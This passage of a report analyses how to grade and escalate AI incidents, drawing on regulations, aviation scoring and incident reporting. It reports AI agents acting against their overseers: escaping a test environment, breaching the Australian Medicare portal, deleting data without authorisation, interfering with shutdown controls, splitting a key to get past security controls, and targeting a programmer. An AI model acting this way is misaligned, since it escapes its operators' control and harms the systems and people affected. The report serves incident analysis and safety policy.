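| State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's coding agent for espionage in several countries | Escalate |
| Thousands of people used the chatbot Grok to make sexual deepfakes without consent | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left its database exposed | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert |
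| Police stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, with AI involvement unconfirmed | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded an influence campaign that used AI | Escalate |
| The Pravda network planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |

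The criteria worked best for sudden, severe incidents in which AI's role was clear, such as the espionage. The deepfakes were harder to assess. Gomez and colleagues estimate that a single deepfake image might rate a 2 or 3, and Grok's users made about 6,700 an hour at the peak. Both the deepfakes and the psychological harm reached level 3 in several categories at once, but neither reached level 4 in any category. The scale had no way to combine categories, and its descriptions didn't fit emotional dependence or loss of dignity well.

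The two cases escalated only because the fourth criterion let the assessors judge many incidents together. Gomez and colleagues rated the combined harm of the deepfakes at level 4 or 5, but it isn't clear how this fits with their finding that no category reached level 4. The escalation seems to depend more on the assessors' judgment of the total harm than on the written scale, and another team might have stopped at level 3.

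Security researchers got into Moltbook's database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which work like passwords for software. The actual harm was a 2 or 3, but Gomez and colleagues thought it could have reached 4 or 5 if criminals had exploited the vulnerability. A grader who recorded only the known outcome would have missed this potential harm, but the near-miss criterion produced an alert.

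The test's ten incidents can't represent every kind of AI risk, and the people who judged them had also written the criteria. Still, the test identifies a gap in the law. California's SB 53 refers to harm from "a single incident" and has no rule for adding incidents together. According to Gomez and colleagues, the EU AI Act accounts for harm spreading at scale but gives no method for detecting a pattern.

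### Standing conditions

Harm can be added up across incidents only if it occurs as separate incidents. Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing conditions" for continuing, low-severity harms across a large population that have no clear beginning or end. Their main example is psychological harm from chatbots. They cite about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users with signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, although OpenAI's underlying figure of 0.07% covers only psychosis and mania. A standing condition isn't a hazard, because the harm is already happening.

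A grader has two options for standing conditions, and both are bad. If the grader grades each conversation separately, the grade never rises above the lower levels. If the grader adds up all the conversations, the total is always severe and international, so the criteria for escalation are permanently met. Gomez and colleagues warn that escalation becomes meaningless if it never stops. This is the same problem as saturation, except that it comes from a single condition that always meets the criteria rather than from many flaws sharing the top grade.

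They propose copying banks, which expect some fraud and raise an alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of a harm would raise the alarm. Suppose a developer samples a million users each week and normally finds signs of psychosis or mania in 700 of them. Chance alone would rarely push the count above about 780, so a count of 900 would warrant an investigation.

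Such monitoring needs several things that don't yet exist. Developers would have to agree on categories, since OpenAI's mental health signs and Anthropic's "disempowerment potential" only partly overlap. They would have to measure continuously instead of publishing occasional studies, and someone would have to set the tolerances. If each developer set its own baseline, two companies could report the same rate and only one would raise an alarm.

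A trigger based only on sudden change could also treat a high level of harm as normal. It would not fire if a steady 700 users in a million were in danger every week. It could also miss a slow increase if the developer kept updating the baseline. Gomez and colleagues note that severe disempowerment potential in Claude conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Their proposal partly addresses this by including sustained increases and fixed thresholds among the possible triggers. A developer should also keep a separate severity grade for the total harm, so that a stable problem stays on its list of things to fix.

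### Whether the error always runs downward

A worst-credible grade is a maximum, so leaving out contexts can never raise it. If the grader judges each included context correctly, the grade is either right or too low.

However, graders make mistakes, and using the maximum as the overall grade means that a single grade that is too high can inflate the result. Suppose 1,000 contexts all deserve a 3, and the grader has an independent 1% chance of wrongly giving each one a 4. The chance that the overall grade is too high is then above 99.99%. Examining more contexts makes graders less likely to miss a real danger but also increases the risk that they include an imaginary one.

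Unlike the maximum harm found in a sample, an estimated rate of grave uses is right on average, but most estimates can still be too low. Suppose one use in 20,000 is grave, and many graders each take a random sample of 10,000 uses. About 61% of them will find no grave uses and estimate a rate of zero. The rest will find at least one and estimate at least twice the true rate. A developer that takes one sample is therefore more likely to underestimate the harm than to overestimate it.

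Grading by known context can also overstate how common harm is, if a grader collects only complaints or prompts that have caused trouble before and doesn't correct for that selection. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real messages that had previously led models to misbehave. For kinds of prohibited content whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the Challenging Prompts, which is close to chance. Such prompts are useful for finding out what a model can do wrong, but not for estimating how often it will happen.

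A grade based on known contexts is therefore not always too low, but leaving out kinds of use, joint failures and harms that add up does lower it. A developer's interests could also lower it. Gomez and colleagues observe that developers see most of the early signs of danger and have the least incentive to report them.

Overstated grades also reduce safety, because they take attention away from worse flaws, so giving a 5 whenever in doubt is not a safe way to avoid understatement. Suppose 20 of a developer's 100 flaws deserve a 5, and its engineers can repair 20. If a cautious grader gives a 5 to 60 flaws, including all 20 that deserve it, engineers who choose among the 60 at random will repair about seven of those 20. If a less cautious grader gives a 5 to only 15 of the 20 and to no other flaws, the engineers will repair at least those 15, so the understated grades do less damage in this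 case.

That result depends on which five flaws the second grader missed. If the harm from the 20 flaws follows a power law with an exponent of 1.2, the worst flaw typically does about as much harm as the ten mildest combined. Missing five mild flaws would then matter little, but a grader is more likely to miss flaws whose dangerous uses are rare, new or spread over many deployments. You can't tell from the number of top grades whether the worst flaw was one of those missed.

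## Limiting the grade by cause, safeguards and access

Some rules limit the grade according to how closely an error is connected to a harm, which safeguards remained, what kind of event occurred, or what an AI agent could access. These rules don't require a stated context or a sample of uses.

### How far a chain of causes may run

The argument for grading almost every flaw a 5 requires only that the flaw could "contribute" to grave harm. The OECD, the European Union and California have each written a rule for how an AI system must be connected to a harm, and a grader could use one of these rules in place of "contribute".

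The OECD's wording is the loosest. An AI hazard "could plausibly lead to" an AI incident, and in an incident the AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. A grader can therefore imagine a plausible event and then follow its indirect effects, and Perset and Aranda set no limit on the number of steps. They also count harm from misuse, intentional or not, and from uses outside the system's intended purpose. Harm to a patient whose nurse got a dose from a chatbot sold as a cooking assistant would count.

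The EU AI Act uses the phrase "directly or indirectly" for serious incidents, in which the harm has already happened. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which covers high-risk systems, explains the phrase with a but-for test, under which an incident or malfunction is a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. The Commission gives four examples of indirect causes. In one, an AI system analyses a medical image incorrectly, which leads a doctor to make a wrong diagnosis that harms the patient. In another, a credit-scoring system wrongly marks someone as unreliable and a lender refuses them a loan. Each example has one human decision between the system's output and the harm, but the test allows any number.

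A but-for test therefore doesn't exclude far-fetched causal chains. Without the overly formal letter, the estranged brother would not have taken offence, driven off angry and crashed. The Commission adds that the use must fit the system's intended purpose or be reasonably foreseeable misuse, and that the incident must not be due to unexpected errors by users. These conditions might exclude harm caused by a nurse misreading a correct answer, but they wouldn't exclude the brother's crash, because writing letters is an intended use of most chatbots and the brother isn't a user.

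The test can also exclude too much. Suppose a chatbot tells a nurse to give ten times the right dose, but an outdated chart on the ward has the same wrong figure, and the nurse would otherwise have used the chart. The patient would have received the same dose at the same time without the chatbot, so the chatbot's error isn't a but-for cause. The error is still as dangerous as it would be on a ward with no chart.

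Wallace and Burnett (2026), in *Addressing AI Harms Is Not Just an Ethics Problem*, recommend applying the but-for test first, then asking whether the AI system made a material contribution, that is, whether it meaningfully shaped, accelerated or amplified the harm, or failed to prevent it. Their white paper, from a company that sells incident-management software, still cited the Commission's guidance as a draft in August 2026. A material-contribution test could cover the ward with the chart. But "failed to prevent" is too broad for a severity grade, because it would count many accidents that a chatbot might have prevented by adding a warning to its answer.

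According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, a reasonable suspicion that an AI system caused a death is enough to require a report. That makes sense for a report, which an investigator can correct later. But a grader who gave every suspected causal link full weight would again count almost any contribution.

California's SB 53 is the strictest of the three. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to harm above a certain size. The harm must also come from a single incident involving one of these kinds of conduct:

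- expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of the developer or user

"Foreseeable" excludes chains of events that make sense only in hindsight, and "material" excludes slight influences, though the law gives no number for either. The list of conduct narrows the rule more than either word does. A misplaced decimal point isn't on the list, so it would not be a catastrophic risk under SB 53 even if it killed 60 patients through shared dosing software.

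| Rule | Harm it covers | Required connection | Letter that leads to a crash | Wrong conversion that leads to a fatal dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD hazard | Harm that could happen | Plausible, including indirect effects | Unclear | Counts |
| EU serious incident, under the draft guidance | Harm that has happened | No harm without the error, in intended use or foreseeable misuse | May count | Counts if the use was intended or foreseeable |
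| SB 53 catastrophic risk | Harm that could happen | Foreseeable and material risk of a material contribution, through listed conduct | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

Each rule in the table is there as a test that a grader could adopt, but the EU duty would legally apply to the conversion only if the product were a high-risk system.

The number of human decisions between an error and a harm is a poor guide to the harm's probability. Three people who each pass on 90% of wrong figures let 73% of them through, while one careful person might let through only one in 1,000. A rule allowing at most one intervening decision would be simpler, but it would count the death of a patient at home who acts on a wrong figure and exclude a death in the hospital because a nurse and a pharmacist both have to let the figure through. CVSS has a better rule for this purpose. Its analysts stop at the final impact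 they are confident an attacker can achieve, however many steps that takes.

Rules about cause can exclude the case of the angry brother, but they do little to exclude the decimal-point error. If a patient at home takes ten times the right dose and dies, the death follows closely from the error, so any reasonable rule based only on causal closeness would count it. SB 53 excludes the death only by leaving out ordinary mistakes altogether, which would be a strange choice for a developer deciding which mistakes to repair.

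### Counting the safeguards that remained

Aviation analysts accept that a death was possible and then ask how much protection remained against it. ARMS, the industry group whose work Nisula presented, included this question in the event-scoring method that ICAO's guidance describes.

An event's value depends on the most credible accident and on the barriers that remained against it. A barrier that had already failed doesn't count, but the one that stopped the event does. "Effective" means that several good barriers remained, while "not effective" means that only luck or exceptional skill prevented the accident. The method's matrix gives these values:

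| Most credible accident | Effective | Limited | Minimal | Not effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft, or three or more deaths | 50 | 102 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Major: one or two deaths, several serious injuries, or major damage | 10 | 21 | 100 | 500 |
| Minor injuries or damage | 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| No accident | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose four people, one of them a baker, receive an answer with a misplaced decimal point. The baker could at worst have ruined a cake, which isn't an accident, so the value is 1.

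Suppose a nurse asks an AI system for a drug dose, and the answer is ten times too high. The pharmacist catches the error, and a second nurse would have checked the dose again at the bedside. One patient could have died, so the analyst uses the "major" row. The barriers were effective, so the value from that row is 10.

On another ward, the pharmacy has closed for the night, and the nurse notices the mistake only because the dose would take ten ampoules instead of one. This barrier is weak because the same dose of a more concentrated version of the drug would have fitted in a single ampoule. The analyst might call the barriers minimal and give the event a 100.

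A patient at home gets the same kind of answer, believes it, but forgets to take the medicine. Only luck prevented the overdose, so the value is 500.

On a scale where one death is a 5, the last three events all get a 5 for their worst credible outcome, but their ARMS values differ by a factor of up to 50. Suppose 60 events could each have killed one person, with 15 in each of the four columns. Grading only the worst outcome gives all 60 the same grade. Under ARMS, 1,350 of the 1,770 possible pairs of events, or about 76%, have different values.

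The ARMS value combines severity with the chance of escalation, so it shouldn't replace the severity grade. The error in the nurse's case could kill, even though the pharmacist caught it. Recording "5, with effective barriers" is more informative than recording only a 10, which is on an unfamiliar scale and could describe a less serious event.

The European Risk Classification Scheme divides the judgment into smaller parts:

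1. The analyst identifies the most likely type of accident, such as a collision in the air.
2. From the possible loss of life, the analyst chooses a letter. X means more than 100 possible deaths, and A means that no accident was likely.
3. The analyst goes through eight kinds of barrier, from the design of the equipment to a last-moment recovery, and decides whether each one stopped the event, remained, failed or did not apply.
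4. Each barrier has a fixed weight. The analyst adds up the weights of those that stopped the event or remained, and converts the total into a number from 0 to 9, where 0 means that no barrier was left.
5. The letter and the number together give a score, such as X2, which has a place on a colour-coded matrix.

Each barrier has a fixed weight, so two analysts can disagree about a barrier only over whether it remained. That makes scores easier to compare than under ARMS, where each analyst judges the barriers as a whole. An equivalent for hospitals would need an agreed list of barriers, perhaps including a dose limit in the software, the pharmacist and the bedside check. A general-purpose chatbot has no such list, because barriers that matter on a hospital ward are absent when someone uses the chatbot in a kitchen.

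Counting safeguards also requires the grader to know whether they work independently. Suppose the pharmacist misses one wrong dose in 20, and so does the nurse who checks at the bedside. One wrong dose in 400 gets past both if they work independently, but one in 20 still does if the nurse accepts whatever the pharmacist has approved. The same problem arises when a company has one copy of a model check another copy's arithmetic, because both may make the same mistake, such as misplacing a decimal point.

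A record of the event should therefore explain what stopped the harm. Wallace and Burnett's template for organisations that investigate hazards as well as harms includes this, along with the worst credible harm and any controls that someone could bypass. But it also includes the "plausible deployment contexts" in which the hazard could cause harm, and for a general-purpose model that list is again open-ended.

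The same thing happens when the developer grades the flaw behind the events. The pharmacist is a safeguard at one hospital and does not come with the model. A developer who counts only the safeguards that go wherever the model goes, such as a built-in calculator, may find none that works in every product. The developer would then rate the barriers "not effective" for every flaw that could kill a patient, and give all those flaws a 500. Grading by safeguards separates events well because they have already happened in particular places, but it can separate flaws only if the developer knows which safeguards surround the model.

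### Lists of events and numerical thresholds

Public health authorities avoid some of these judgments by naming events that always require a report. Under the International Health Regulations, adopted in 2005, a country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by wild poliovirus, or a new subtype of human influenza. The country doesn't have to estimate how many people the patient might infect before reporting the case, because waiting to see whether an outbreak becomes large would defeat the purpose of reporting it.

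A short list would miss a new disease, so the regulations also have a general test. For other events, including outbreaks of unknown cause, officials answer four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

The country has to notify the WHO if the answer to at least two of the questions is yes. For some diseases, such as cholera and Ebola, officials always have to go through the questions but don't always have to file a report.

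An AI regulator could use a similar list. The stress test of escalation criteria included one, under which help with a biological weapon always counted. act legal lists a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Whoever applies such a rule has to establish what happened, not everything that could have followed. A sensible list would not include the decimal-point error, so the error would not automatically get a 5.

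An incident in July 2026 shows why a list could help. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable under the Act but future incidents may not be. If a list included models leaving their test environment, the developer would have to report the next escape even if it did no damage.

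SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk uses numerical thresholds. It requires a possible contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. These thresholds are easy to apply once the harm has happened, apart from disputes about what counts as a serious injury. But they fall at different levels on the severity scale from the survey of 272 experts, where an accident with 51 deaths would be a 3 and a loss of just over $1 billion would be a 4.

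Even when the threshold is exact, the estimate of potential harm again depends on context, such as how many hospitals the grader chooses to count. Suppose the decimal-point error gets into dosing software and could credibly kill three patients at each hospital that uses it. The possible toll is 30 if the grader counts ten hospitals and 60 if the grader counts 20. A grader who borrowed SB 53's number without its list of conduct would exclude the toll of 30 and include the toll of 60.

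The Commission's draft guidance sets a low threshold for serious harm to property. The damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price and leave the property unfit for its intended use. Damage of €26 that makes a €500 oven unusable could therefore count as serious, while a €2 billion factory would need more than €100 million of damage. This protects people with little property, but it would make "serious" a common grade. The threshold for violations of fundamental rights is much higher, and only significant interference on a large scale would have to be reported. The Commission explains that without a filter, authorities could receive many reports that need no action, which is similar to the worry about saturation.

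Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe several ways to decide what people should report. A reporting scheme can accept any possible problem, list particular types of incident, or set a threshold based on outcomes, on how a system behaved or on a breach of procedure. They leave open which approach would suit AI.

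Mandatory reporting thresholds, which usually cover deaths, serious injuries and similar harms, can bring in information regulators would otherwise lack. One analysis that Wei and Heim cite estimated that device manufacturers submitted 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's central database because the law required them to. Another found that when companies had to report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general, consumer complaints about identity theft fell by 10.1% on average. The companies may have become more careful because they expected to have to report incidents.

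A high threshold excludes most of the events an investigator could learn from. In one hospital study, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, and 82% caused none. If those proportions held for AI, a rule that covered only major harm would leave out more than 99 of every 100 incidents. By another estimate, there are up to 300 times as many near-misses as harmful events. SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk is far above "major harm" in a hospital, so almost every useful warning would fall below it.

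Companies can interpret vague rules in their own favour. When US car-safety rules were unclear about which documents manufacturers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they affected safety. One later recalled cars for the problems it had disputed. Precise rules can still have loopholes. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the intruder had also taken the key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

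Wei and Heim therefore recommend combining mandatory reports with voluntary ones for near-misses and flaws. The leading example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the FAA and which has received more than 2 million reports since 1975. People trust it partly because NASA doesn't regulate airlines. American railways copied the idea, but only 23 of 800 companies joined, so setting up a voluntary channel doesn't guarantee that companies will use it.

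A list, a threshold and a voluntary channel can each determine which cases someone must review, but none of them ranks the cases below the threshold or outside the list. A developer with 100 flaws, none involving a weapon, a theft of model weights or an escape, still has to grade all 100. The list helps mainly by making it less risky to grade those other flaws moderately, because a dangerous event of a listed kind gets attention whatever its grade.

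### Access as a limit on AI agents

An AI agent can take actions itself, so a grader can look at what it has access to instead of imagining every use. An agent that can read a calendar but can't send messages or spend money might tell its user the wrong time for a meeting, but it can't empty the user's bank account, whatever the user does for a living.

The limit is sometimes easy to calculate. Suppose a company gives an agent a payment card, and the bank declines any charge that would bring the total above $5,000. The agent can lose at most $5,000 through the card, which is a 1 for financial loss on the survey's scale. If the agent could make transfers from an account that holds $5 million, the worst loss would be a 3. A grader can work this out from the account balance and the bank's rules, without listing everything the company might buy.

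A developer could also sort deployments by access. Agents have many uses but far fewer basic kinds of access, such as reading files, changing them, sending messages, making payments and controlling machinery. A flaw could have one grade for agents that can only read and another for agents that can make payments. This wouldn't work for a chatbot that only gives advice. The model that misplaces the decimal point in a dose can kill a patient without using any tools, because the patient takes the medicine.

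In October 2026, the US national standards agency (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which recommends limiting agents' access. "Super intelligence" is the document's term for AI. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The first practice, on technical controls, includes "least privilege", under which an agent gets only the access it needs for its task. The agencies also recommend restricting an agent's network access to a list of approved destinations where possible, sending its traffic through a monitored gateway, and using machines that the developer discards after one task.

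The agencies define a "control incident" as an occurrence in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and those actions compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition depends on what the agent did, not on how much harm followed, and an incident may or may not affect anyone outside the organisation. A near-miss is an occurrence that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. An action that an attacker tricked the agent into taking counts as instructed, so it isn't the primary cause of a control incident.

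Severity depends on factors such as the agent's actions and how much they affected internal or external systems. An investigator can look for both in the logs. The agencies tell organisations to establish their own severity scoring, and they list severity scores as an area for future work, so there is no common scale yet.

### The breach of the Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's research team had asked the agent to use the internet to research public spending on medicines. The agent tried different ways of getting the information and obtained both public and non-public files. As of September 24, there was no evidence that it had obtained personal information or that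 the breach had spread through the wider network of Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, but investigations were continuing.

The actual harm known at that point was small. The portal held non-sensitive information, so a grader might give the breach a 1 or a 2. The worst credible outcome depends on what the grader means by "access":

| What the grader counts | What the agent could reach | What limits the grade |
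|---|---|---|
| The access that the task called for | Public information on the internet | The agent stays within its task |
| The access that the agent gained | Non-public files on the portal | The portal's contents |
| Other systems it could have entered in the same way | Possibly other government systems | The defences of those systems |

A grader who counted only the first kind would have ruled out the breach before it happened. The second kind is much better supported, because an investigator can check what the portal held. If it held no personal records, the agent couldn't have taken any from it, so the grader could leave a mass leak of medical records out of the grade for that system.

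The third kind is hard to bound. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems were potentially compromised. A grader in September could not safely have assumed that the agent's access stopped at the portal. But it would also be wrong to assume that the agent could have entered every government database, because a hospital's records may be far better protected than a statistics portal.

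Monitoring did little to limit the possible harm. OpenAI told the BBC that it learned of the breach in August, while reviewing misaligned activity by its models. It emailed a general Australian government mailbox on September 10, and the report reached the country's cybersecurity centre five days later. A safeguard that takes about two months to find a problem might stop slow data theft, but it can't stop an agent from deleting a database in a minute. A grader who counted monitoring as an effective barrier would have to show that it worked quickly enough.

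Under the US agencies' definition, the breach would probably be a control incident, because nobody had told the agent to enter the portal without permission. That classification doesn't depend on how bad the breach could have been, so it is more useful for deciding whether to investigate than for grading severity.

### What remains when agents exceed their access

The Medicare breach is one of several cases in which an agent did more than its operator allowed. Mawson (2026), in *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*, reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had recorded 30 incidents since 2022, including unauthorised deletions of files and databases, intrusions, financial transactions and interference with shutdown controls. Mawson also describes an OpenAI agent that published a secret access key while trying to obtain another team's work, and split the key into pieces to get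 past security controls.

Thirty known incidents show that an operator's permission isn't a reliable limit, but not how often agents exceed their access, since nobody knows how many incidents went unrecorded or how many tasks agents completed without one. The US agencies also conclude that permission isn't a reliable limit, and advise developers to design security expecting that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". An always-report list that included every such case might soon produce too many reports to read.

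This objection defeats a limit that is only an instruction. If a user tells an agent to spend no more than $5,000, but the agent can use the whole $5 million account, the worst credible loss is $5 million. Gartner analyst George Spafford makes the same point about companies' written policies, which can't physically stop an agent from making a destructive error.

A limit is stronger when something outside the agent enforces it. The bank can decline a payment whatever the agent decides, and an agent on a machine with no network connection can't contact a portal. Such limits can still fail if the agent finds the password for the bank's settings or someone reconnects the machine. The grader should therefore consider which safeguards the agent would have to defeat, as well as what its operator permitted.

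One possible rule is to grade an agent by the worst it could do after getting past any single control. This resembles the FAA's rule that no single failure may be catastrophic. If the agent with the card could raise its own spending limit by exploiting one weakness, the grader would use the higher limit. If the agent also had to defeat a separate approval system at the bank, the grader could keep the loss at $5,000, provided the two controls were independent.

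This rule would need revision as models improve. OpenAI has said that its Astra model, with the right tools and access, can find previously unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Against an agent like that, two controls with the same kind of weakness may be no better than one. The grade could therefore rise when the operator switches to a more capable model, even if the permissions and everything else stay the same.

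The rule gives a manageable answer only if the agent can reach few systems. An agent whose gateway lets it contact 20 approved websites is one weakness away from at most those 20 and whatever they connect to, which a grader can examine. An agent with open internet access is one weakness away from every poorly defended system online, including some that control physical equipment. The list of systems it could have reached is again too long for a grader to finish.
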